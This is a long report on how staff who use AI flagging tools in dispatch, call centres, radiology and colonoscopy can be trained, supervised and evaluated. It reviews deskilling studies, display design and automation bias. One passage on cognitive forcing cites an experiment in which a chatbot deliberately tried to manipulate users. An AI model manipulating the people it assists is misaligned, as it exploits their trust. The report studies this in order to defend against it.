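Acting on a false alarm can do much more harm. Decisions to send the police to a caller's home, or to mark a bank customer's account as vulnerable, should depend on what the person has said or on other solid evidence. A commercial call handler also needs to know what to do if a caller answers yes to the suicide question. The employer has to provide a trained colleague who can join the call and a rule for contacting the emergency services. If a caller asks whether software is analysing the call, the operator should answer truthfully.

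### Monitoring and targets

Employers can undo this training by rewarding staff for following prompts. Suppose a call handler gets 20 distress prompts in a shift and ten are false alarms. If the employer measures how often a prompt leads to a sympathetic phrase, a handler who reads out "I'm sorry this is so difficult" every time scores 100%, while one who judges every prompt correctly scores 50%. Time targets can have the opposite effect, because a handler who is already over the limit has a reason to close the prompt without asking the caller anything.

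Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates, a non-profit group, told Beekman that human control over care decisions could erode if dispatchers had an incentive to agree with the AI. Seattle's lack of penalties is a sensible protection. But dispatchers there know that AI from the same company checks whether they asked the right questions on completed calls, so some may follow prompts just to be safe.

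Some commercial call centres also use software to score the handler's own voice for qualities such as energy or empathy. Research on the effects is thin. In *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers, not specifically call handlers, about emotion-reading software. The workers saw the software as a deep invasion of privacy, and the researchers concluded that it could pressure people to perform the emotions their employer expects. Handlers who are concentrating on sounding warm have less attention for the caller.

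*The Effects of Performance Monitoring on Emotional Labor and Well-Being in Call Centers* (Holman, Chissick and Totterdell, 2002) surveyed 347 agents at two British call centres. Agents who felt intensely monitored reported worse well-being, while those who thought the monitoring was meant to help them improve reported better well-being. This suggests that the purpose of monitoring matters, though a single survey can't show whether the agents' views of monitoring or the differences in well-being came first. It is reasonable to suspect that monitored staff follow more wrong prompts, but neither study measured this and it remains untested.

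### EU limits on emotion recognition

In the European Union, much of this voice scoring is illegal. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices apply the ban to systems that use biometric data such as the voice, for example to track call-centre employees' anger. Under the guidelines, the exception is narrow and does not cover general monitoring of stress.

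The guidelines allow an employer to use emotion recognition for a worker's personal training if the results do not reach the personnel department and cannot affect appraisal or promotion. A simulator that scores how calm a trainee sounds would have to meet those conditions.

Customers have less protection than staff. Under the guidelines, the workplace ban does not stop a call centre from analysing its customers' anger or impatience, for instance to help staff cope with angry callers. Such software is high-risk under the Act, so the employer's duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the centre has had to tell people that it is using emotion recognition on them. A recorded notice at the start of the call could do this, so the handler need not mention a particular flag. Because the handler is on the same call, the centre must also make sure that the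 software does not analyse the handler's emotions.

Software that infers distress only from a transcript is not covered by these rules on emotion recognition, because written words are not biometric data. It may still be high-risk as an employment system if it evaluates workers' performance. A handler could therefore see the same "distressed" flag from two products that the law treats differently, but would need the same training for both.

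## Keeping the ability to work without the tool

Practice with flags prepares operators for shifts when the tool is running, but sometimes it isn't. In Copenhagen the tool processed only about three-quarters of calls, so dispatchers handled the rest without it, whether or not they knew. A hospital can postpone some colonoscopies when its software fails, but dispatchers have to handle cardiac arrest calls immediately.

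Staff also need unaided skill while the tool is on. A radiologist who can't find a wrist fracture herself can't catch one the software misses, and she has little basis for rejecting a false alarm.

Staff may also move to a workplace without such a tool. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, writes that her unit at Stanford tried polyp-detection software for three months, found no significant benefit and stopped using it.

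### Losing a skill, never gaining it and learning it wrongly

The word "deskilling" often covers three problems that need different remedies.

An experienced radiologist may lose a skill because she has stopped reading scans without the software. Refresher practice may be enough to restore it.

A trainee endoscopist who has always had the software on may learn to steer the scope and respond to the boxes on the screen, but never learn to search every fold of the bowel. His results look normal until he works without the software, and then he needs teaching in how to search, from the beginning.

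Another trainee may learn the tool's mistakes. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of detection methods, polyp software helps less, or less consistently, with sessile serrated lesions, which are often flat and pale. If she learns to recognise polyps from the boxes the software draws, she may start to see an unmarked flat lesion as normal. More practice would strengthen that habit unless an expert or a laboratory result showed her the mistake.

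### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that doctors lose skill. Four Polish centres introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the software was automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers looked back at diagnostic colonoscopies from about three months before and after the introduction, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures with the new system.

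The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
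|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, or about a fifth, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so the missed growths were probably less dangerous ones, but advanced adenomas were too rare for a firm conclusion.

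### Did the software cause the fall?

A comment in the same journal, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. That claim is stronger than the design allows, because no centre went without AI over the same winter to show whether detection would have fallen anyway.

Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. But these figures exclude the screening examinations that had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much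 less.

It is harder to dismiss the possibility that the patients changed, since people from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so the rate should have risen. But the later patients were also slightly younger, which would tend to lower the rate, and the adjustment for age only separated people under 60 from those aged 60 or over. For more than a third of patients, the reason for the examination was unknown.

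The results with the software on also raise doubts. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, compared with 28.4% a few months earlier without any software. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which such software raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If the patients were alike, either the doctors had become too much worse for the software to make up the difference, or it was helping far less than usual. A simpler explanation for the low rates both with and without the software would be that fewer of the later patients had adenomas. The gap between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be due to chance.

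Zhou adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that it is unclear whether all the patients later examined without the tool were randomly assigned. The rate fell most, from 39.7% to 27.6%, at the centre where it had started highest, and an unusually high figure often drops back by itself.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Someone who expects the tool to draw a box may search less actively when it is off. This explanation is more hopeful for trainers, because changing a habit is probably easier than relearning a skill.

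The journal published several letters about the study. In one with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may simply move their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that staff need when the tool fails or misleads them. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that the study generates hypotheses, and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

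### Later studies found no lasting loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With software | After its removal |
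|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while the software was on. Their later rate of 36.3% mostly reflects which doctors did the later examinations rather than a lasting gain. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase, and almost no gain remains once the analysis allows for differences between doctors. Neither group became significantly better or worse at working unaided.

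The result is reassuring, but it does not rule out a lasting fall of up to about 5 points in either group. The inexperienced doctors also gained about seventeen months of experience between the first and last phases, which may have hidden some loss.

The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors studied by Pedersen and colleagues had stopped using it. Doctors might therefore search less carefully while they are used to the software and recover after they stop using it.

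A Japanese study casts some doubt on that explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre where half the rooms had the software. Doctors there also alternated between aided and unaided work, but their unaided detection did not decline. Those who had been good at finding adenomas improved, and the others stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomed the result but noted that the research team included developers of the software. The study also excluded patients examined by novices, so it can't show whether beginners fail to acquire the skill.

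Sánchez concluded in October 2026 that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting any loss of unaided skill is. Employers have reason to monitor how well staff work without a recognition tool, but not to assume that everyone who uses one is getting worse.

### When people learn from a tool

Some tools leave their users better at working alone. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. During text chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average.

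The assistant sometimes broke down for minutes or hours. During these outages, agents who had been using it still finished chats about 15% to 25% faster than before they had it. The gain was small if an outage came after one month and larger after three, which is consistent with agents gradually learning from the suggestions. However, outages were rare, the chats during them may have been easier, and the researchers could measure only how long those chats took, not whether they solved the customer's problem.

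The call-centre assistant suggested replies rather than flagging signs. A suggested reply gives the agent a complete example of good work, and the customer's answer shows how well it went. A box around a polyp shows where that polyp is, but not how to search for the next one. The agents also followed only about 38% of the suggestions, so they kept practising on their own. An endoscopist might learn from the boxes what small polyps look like, but the Norwegian trainees' gain did not clearly last without the software.

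A trainer could help staff learn by adding the missing explanation. When the tool flags a cardiac arrest that a dispatcher missed, the trainer can replay the call and point out the gasps or the caller's words that should have raised suspicion.

### When trainees should start using the tool

*Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, sets out the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. In the society's vote, 93% agreed that clinicians need basic competence in standard endoscopy before using AI. The society acknowledges that no study directly supports this, and makes no recommendation on whether AI should be available from the first day of training.

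The case for learning unaided first is that trainees have to develop a way of searching. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in another of the letters, warn that trainees may end up "looking for AI markings and not for polyps". According to an editorial described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, the software could also hide a trainee's weaknesses until the software is taken away.

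When trainees practise without the software, their patients lose its benefit. In Norway, inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in about 8 more of every 100 colonoscopies with the software on. A supervisor could recover much of that benefit by watching the software's output on a second screen and pointing out missed polyps before the scope leaves each part of the bowel. The trainee would still search unaided and would immediately learn what she missed. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement, and she may search less carefully if she knows that someone will correct her.

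Dispatchers can use simulated calls to learn to recognise a cardiac arrest before they see any prompts from the tool. This doesn't put callers at risk, so training without the tool first is an easy choice for dispatchers. For endoscopists, it is reasonable only with close supervision.

### Unaided sessions for experienced staff

Both letters recommend regular periods with the AI off. The Polish study is weak support for this advice, because its doctors worked without the software in 47% of their diagnostic colonoscopies after it was introduced. If the software did damage their performance, unaided work alone did not protect them. The Japanese doctors had a similar mix of aided and unaided work, and their performance did not decline.

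Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer. Budzyń and colleagues' reply cites *Flying the needles*, a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, as evidence that heavy automation weakens pilots' manual skills. In a simulator, long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew a manual approach less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. Airline pilots who haven't made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days must practise again before they carry passengers.

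The comparison with pilots supports having practised recently without the tool, but a hospital can't use it to work out how much practice is enough. Pilots see at once when they drift off course, whereas an endoscopist who misses a polyp gets no sign of the error. An unaided session without feedback may therefore do much less for an endoscopist than a manual landing does for a pilot.

The harm to patients from unaided colonoscopies is uncertain. In a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies for US veterans, adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at sites that adopted the software, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. At that rate, a doctor who did ten unaided colonoscopies a month would miss adenomas in about five more patients a year than with the software. But ReachMD's *AI-Assisted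 Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026) describes a German trial in which experienced doctors did about equally well with and without AI, so the harm may be close to zero for some doctors' patients.

The software's effect might even be negative. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors in the study found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the software. It suggests that boxes around trivial growths may distract doctors from serious ones. The study matched patients instead of assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed.

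Radiologists and dispatchers can practise without the tool on old scans and recorded or simulated calls. Colonoscopy videos are a weaker substitute for live practice, because the viewer doesn't control where the scope points.

### Outage drills and minimum numbers

Regular practice without the tool maintains staff's recognition skills, and an outage drill tests whether the whole service can cope when the tool fails. During a simulated shift, the trainer stops the prompts without warning. The dispatcher should discover this through the agreed status check, tell the supervisor and keep asking every caller about consciousness and breathing. The trainer then restores the tool and checks that staff know which calls it did not process.

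The drill takes staff time but puts no caller at risk. Secretly removing the prompts from live calls would be more realistic, but it would take help away from callers for the sake of practice. The case for drills is mostly common sense, because no study here measured whether they improve performance in a real outage.

Managers can easily check whether staff have handled a minimum number of cases, but dispatchers handle too few real cardiac arrests to meet a minimum reliably. Simulated arrests can count towards it. In endoscopy, Pedersen and colleagues cite thresholds of 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women for reaching adequate detection. Those figures are for learning the skill, and maintaining it may take far fewer.

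Meeting a quota also shows only that someone has practised. Among 100 unaided colonoscopies, chance alone could move a detection rate of 28% by about 9 percentage points in either direction. Ten unaided cases a month may keep a doctor in practice, but a department would need many months of results to detect a modest decline in that doctor's detection rate.

### A sample schedule

This schedule would suit an endoscopy department or an emergency call centre. The frequencies are starting points that a service should adjust to its own results.

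| When | Endoscopists | Dispatchers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Record three to six months of unaided detection rates | Record how many confirmed arrests the team recognises | Expert agreement on monitoring; the period is a judgement |
| Initial training | Search unaided while a supervisor watches the software | Recognise arrests on simulated calls before seeing prompts | Expert agreement on basic competence; the method is a judgement |
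| Every month | Ten unaided colonoscopies, with a colleague watching the software | Four simulated calls without prompts, two of them arrests | Indirect evidence for recent practice; the numbers are a judgement |
| Every six months | A drill in which the software fails during a simulated procedure | An unannounced outage during a simulated shift | Judgement |
| After three months away | A supervised unaided session before independent work | Simulated calls until performance is back to standard | Analogy with pilots |
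| Every year | Compare aided and unaided detection | Compare recognition with and without prompts, using simulated calls | van de Sande and colleagues' proposal; the interval is a judgement |

A service can record baseline unaided rates only before it introduces the tool. Without them, it can't tell whether a doctor with a low unaided rate has lost skill or never had it. If the aided and unaided rates are both below the baseline, as they were in Poland, the department should first check whether its patients have changed. If only the unaided rate falls, and keeps falling for several months, more unaided practice with feedback is a sensible response.

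## What the display and the workflow must do instead of training

A course has to reach every member of staff, and people forget much of it within months. A change to the tool or the job applies on every shift, even to recruits who haven't taken the course yet. A bad change also causes harm on every shift, so managers should want evidence for a new display as much as for a new course.

### How many flags to show

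The threshold for flagging a finding can change a diagnosis even when the image is much the same. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Software scored every finding and put a red triangle beside those that scored at least 60%. Radiologists who saw this output from the start reported 20% of the findings that scored just below the line (55% to 59%) and 48% of those just above it (60% to 65%). The evidence just above and below the line probably differed little, so most of the increase came from the triangle.

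Whoever sets the threshold therefore influences decisions about patients they never see. The company in this experiment chose 60% because it made the software more accurate, but a plain accuracy figure counts a missed emergency and a needless mark equally. A hospital or ambulance service should compare the consequences of the two errors, as it would for an action threshold, rather than just accept the supplier's setting.

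Raising the threshold is a poor way to reduce false alarms when misses are deadly. A service can often remove useless flags instead. A dispatcher who has already started resuscitation instructions gains nothing from a cardiac arrest flag, so the software can hide it without losing any detections. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that advice appearing after a clinician has entered the order may be superfluous on the ward, even if clinicians took it seriously in a study.

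The tool can also abstain from cases it handles badly. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) proposes that people who see themselves as experts find it tiring to keep deciding whether to trust AI, and would accept more of its advice if it sometimes abstained. A department could switch off its fracture software for children's elbows if it gets one in four of them wrong. The screen would then have to show "not assessed" so that staff don't take the missing flag to mean there is no fracture.

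### Who judges first

Fogliato's experiment also tested when to show radiologists the software's output. Eleven saw it with the image, and eight others had to record their own diagnosis first. The accuracy figures below cover the findings that experts rarely dispute.

| | Saw the output at once | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that they reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the software was right | 96% | 94% |
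| Accuracy when the software was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per image | 191 seconds | 189 seconds |

Judging first made people less likely to follow the software, whether it was right or wrong. The differences are small and may be due to chance, but at face value, judging first lowered accuracy by 2 points when the software was right and raised it by 4 when the software was wrong. At those rates, judging first would improve overall accuracy only if the software was wrong more than a third of the time, and it was wrong on 6% of all findings.

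The main problem was that people rarely changed their minds once they had committed to an answer. They revised only 5% of the findings that differed from the software's, although the software was more accurate than they were.

A larger trial offers some support for the same conclusion. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors written cases and a chatbot designed to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors who saw the chatbot's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the chatbot's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. Judging first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half among doctors who followed the instructions. The researchers did not plant errors in the chatbot's answers, so the trial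 could show little of any protection that judging first might give against such errors.

One design fault was that doctors who went first pasted their answers into the chatbot, which was instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, the chatbot's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the chatbot went first. Software that gives a second opinion should not receive the doctor's diagnoses.

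An independent first reading does not rule out passive agreement with the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then saw the AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, their most common reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

On this evidence, judging first makes most sense for a tool that is new to the site or often wrong, and for trainees who still have to learn to search. It should not be a universal rule. A department that adopts it should also require the reader to go back to the marked area whenever the two disagree, or the flag will change very little. A dispatcher can't put off a cardiac arrest flag while she records an opinion, but a script that makes her ask every caller about consciousness and breathing serves a similar purpose.

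### Showing how sure the tool is

Showing a percentage beside a flag may have little effect on decisions. Fogliato's radiologists could see the score for every finding, yet their decisions still shifted abruptly when the triangle appeared. Swedish dispatchers followed high-confidence and low-confidence recommendations almost equally often. The percentage may also be misleading. Fogliato and colleagues had to warn participants that their software's scores might not be true probabilities. Before displaying a score, a service should check that about 80 of every 100 flags marked "80%" are correct.

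A trial from Pakistan had a better result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. All the physicians had at least 10 hours of training in using a chatbot. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three cases. One group saw only the advice. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic-light colour. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

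The rating was the average of ratings from three other language models, each from a different family, not ChatGPT's own estimate of its confidence. These physicians in effect had three more AI opinions, which may have helped them more than the reminder to be careful. A hospital with a single fracture tool would have to buy others to do the same. If all the models made the same error, showing a green light could be worse than showing no light.

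The trial also can't show how much each aid helped, because the same group received both. This matters to a buyer, since a general accuracy figure costs almost nothing and a rating for every case needs more software. The case rating probably had the larger effect. A general figure is the same for all six cases, so a physician can't use it to decide which three to doubt, although it might make her check all of them more carefully.

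An average over six cases doesn't show whether physicians rejected more wrong advice or accepted more right advice. Either would be a step towards calibrated trust. But in the same group's earlier trial, errors in the advice lowered AI-literate physicians' scores by about 14 points, so even if the two trials are comparable, the aids may have failed to prevent much of the harm.

### Whether the tool should explain itself

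Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether seeing why software suspects pneumonia helps clinicians tell when the reason is a bad one. The 457 hospital clinicians in the study judged written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients whose lungs were failing. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the AI predictions, for example by making pneumonia seem likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas of the X-ray the model had used. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the biased model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

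Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. This 2.2-point difference was not statistically significant, though the data are consistent with heatmaps having a benefit of up to about 7 points. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a visual explanation raised it only to 88.5%.

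A newer experiment seems to contradict this. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases, most of them with help from GPT-4. Those who read its step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only its diagnosis, and 12.2 points higher than those without help.

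The contradiction is smaller than it looks. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned in steps (80% of cases against 75%), which may explain some of the gain, although the step-by-step format still did better in an analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors. But when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about equally often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) and with the plain diagnosis (30.6%). Better explanations may help people use good advice without protecting them from bad advice, as Jabbour's team had hoped explanations would. Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses did much worse, following the first choice 80.0% of the time when it was wrong.

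Explanations do reduce over-reliance on AI in some simpler tasks. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, a full explanation made people less likely to accept a wrong suggestion when they were looking for the shortest path through a diagram or correcting spelling. A partial explanation helped less. Anyone can check a proposed path link by link, but checking a heatmap requires reading the X-ray.

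If that is the reason for the difference, an explanation is worth showing only when it makes checking quicker. A cardiac arrest flag might show the caller's own words, such as "sort of breathing", so that the dispatcher knows what to ask about. No trial has shown that this works, and seeing the words might just as easily lead her to believe a false alarm.

### Making people think before they accept

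Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they accept advice. People can be made to record their own judgement before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or pause to consider another diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such forcing steps in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and choose a replacement. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people copied it in 64% of decisions if they saw only its advice and an explanation, and in 48% if they also had a forcing step. On the same meals, people with a forcing step found the right ingredient 27% of the time,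 compared with 49% for people with no AI, so the step only partly offset the harm from wrong advice. Across all meals, the step did not improve accuracy.

People also found the system more complex with a forcing step. One researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM thinks professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate such steps better than ordinary users, which is plausible but untested here. Staff opinion is a poor way to choose between displays, because the people who liked and trusted the AI most did worst when it was wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes clinicians who used a chatbot on difficult eye cases and became more confident and felt less strain, even when it had led them from a right answer to a wrong one.

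Requiring people to do more before they act on AI advice does not always protect them better. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. A short warning at the right moment cut the share of manipulative suggestions they followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the researchers detected no benefit over giving no warning. The paper also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which forcing steps failed to protect people from biased AI advice. The chatbot experiment had only 30 people in each group and nothing was at stake, but its results are a reason to try a short warning before adding more demanding steps.

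Taking a few seconds to think before acting on a sepsis flag does little harm on a ward, but a compulsory ten-second wait on an emergency call would delay resuscitation every time the AI's alert was right.

#### Reasons for overriding

*Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends recording overrides so that a laboratory can audit them and improve the tool. But the extra work can discourage staff from overriding, the same drawback as in the radiology department that wanted written reasons only for rejected marks. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation of psychologists working with AI, adding a small confirmation step to overrides sharply raised acceptance of the AI's output. This is weak evidence, because the simulation partly reflects its designers' assumptions about behaviour, but the direction of the effect is believable.

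A service can keep its record of overrides and remove the bias by making it equally easy to accept or reject a flag. Staff could record "confirmed" or "not confirmed" with one tap, and the software could require a written reason for a random tenth of all cases, both accepted and rejected. Auditors would then also learn why people accept wrong flags, which override records don't include.

### Time and authority

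*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites findings that automation bias is strongest under time pressure, in rare or ambiguous cases, and where an interface encourages acceptance by default. Of these conditions, only the interface is easy to change, since hospitals often buy a tool because staff are short of time and the cases are hard.

A manager can at least measure how long checking takes. If fracture software flags 26 of every 100 X-rays and a proper second look takes 40 seconds, checking adds about 17 minutes per 100 images. If the department has already raised its reading target because the software was supposed to save time, radiologists have to make up those minutes by looking less carefully elsewhere. Strong and colleagues describe checking as hidden work, along with settling disagreements and recording reasons, which measures of speed tend to leave out.

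A dispatcher needs permission to reopen a question and to act against the tool's output without asking a supervisor, and somebody on each shift needs the power to switch the tool off. Giving staff this authority costs less than paying for more of their time. An operator who is blamed for a decision should be able to change it. Thirteen of the papers that Strong and colleagues reviewed hold that the clinician remains responsible for the decision, and two add that suppliers and workflow designers increasingly shape it.

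In a 2026 review, Strong and colleagues found that success repeatedly depended on how well the tool fitted the task and the workflow, on training, and on trust that matched the tool's accuracy. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that the factors that came up most were clinicians' expertise, their earlier attitudes to AI and the use of explanations. Experts may gain less from AI than other clinicians, though the results were mixed.

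Both reviews found that explanations can help or harm. Of the 53 studies on explanations or confidence displays in Strong's review, 38 reported benefits, while 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or over-reliance. Jackson's team found that explanations raised trust in wrong advice as well as right advice. Researchers have studied staffing and authority far less, and only 11 of the 140 studies in Strong's review focused on putting a tool into practice. Heatmaps are much quicker to test than staffing levels, so the number of studies is a poor guide to what matters most on a ward.

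### Choosing the remedy

Withdrawing the tool should be an option from the start. If staff do no better with it than without it after a fair trial of changes to the display and workflow, the service is paying for flags that take up attention. Staff who have come to depend on the tool may need to practise without it before the service withdraws it.

| Observed problem | What to check first | Remedy |
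|---|---|---|
| Staff don't know what the tool covers | Ask them about specific cases | Training: a short briefing |
| Staff give up correct judgements when the tool disagrees | How often the tool is wrong | Training on its real errors; redesign so that staff judge first if it is often wrong |
| Staff overlook signs that the tool has not flagged | Whether they find similar signs with the tool off | Training with the tool on if they do; training in the unaided skill if they don't |
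| Staff ignore correct flags | What share of flags is right, and how many could change a decision | Redesign of the threshold or removal of useless flags; training if most flags are right |
| Flags arrive after the decision | The times in the log | Redesign: a faster flag or none |
| Staff treat an unprocessed case as clear | What the screen shows when the tool is off or abstains | Redesign: a visible "not assessed" message |
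| Staff accept doubtful flags because rejecting them takes longer | The number of steps for each choice | Redesign: equal effort for both |
| Staff check well in practice but not on busy shifts | Whether any colleagues manage it on the same shift | Staffing or a lower target if nobody does; more practice under load if some do |
| Staff notice an error but may not act on it | The script, the rules and who can approve an override | Redesign of the job: authority to override |
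| The tool is often wrong for one group of patients or callers | Errors by group | Redesign: switch it off for that group; withdrawal if the service can't |
| Results are no better with the tool than without it | A comparison with the flags hidden | Withdrawal |
| Nobody can find out whether the flags are right | Whether any later record could settle it | Withdrawal, or use only to prompt a harmless question |

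## Testing whether the training worked

A service that chooses training over a redesign still needs to check whether the training changed anyone's decisions. Educators often use Kirkpatrick's model, which sorts the evidence into four levels: whether people liked the course, what they learned, what they do differently at work, and what results follow for patients or the organisation. Most evaluations measure only the first two. *Use of Digital Technology for Developing Communication Skills*, a review of training for doctors and medical students, found that 114 of 121 studies measured only satisfaction or learning. Six measured behaviour in clinical practice, and one measured results for patients. Studies of clinical informatics courses measure behaviour more often (10 of 27), but *Clinical Informatics Education to Advance Learning Health Systems* also found only one study that measured results.

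### Why the usual measures mislead

Satisfaction scores hardly distinguish a good course from a bad one, because people tend to like their courses. *Applications of the Kirkpatrick Model in Post-secondary Health Sciences Education* found mostly positive reactions across the postgraduate and professional courses it reviewed. A radiologist may also enjoy a talk about AI more than a session showing her three correct diagnoses that she abandoned.

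Knowledge scores don't measure whether staff act on what they know. A dispatcher can correctly answer on a test that the tool misses 15% of cardiac arrests and still skip the breathing question when the tool raises no flag. In the Berlin experiment, most of the students who had only heard a warning overlooked the aid's first miss.

Stated trust only weakly predicts behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how far they relied on an AI system explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 68 health workers, mostly nurses, to accept or reject AI recommendations on written cases. The workers trusted the wrong recommendations less than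 the right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). More than half of all the recommendations were wrong, so the acceptance rate is a poor guide to ordinary work. Still, a trainer who looked only at the trust ratings would have thought these staff were coping well.

Overall agreement with the tool and overall accuracy both combine cases where the tool was right with cases where it was wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians a chatbot that cited its sources. Their accuracy on skin-disease questions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the chatbot's output, but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

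### Four shares to calculate

For each test case, the assessor needs the operator's first judgement, the tool's output, the final decision and the true answer. Silence counts as an output meaning "nothing found". Two shares then cover all the cases:

Wrong outputs followed = wrong outputs that the final decision matches ÷ all wrong outputs

Right outputs rejected = right outputs that the final decision contradicts ÷ all right outputs

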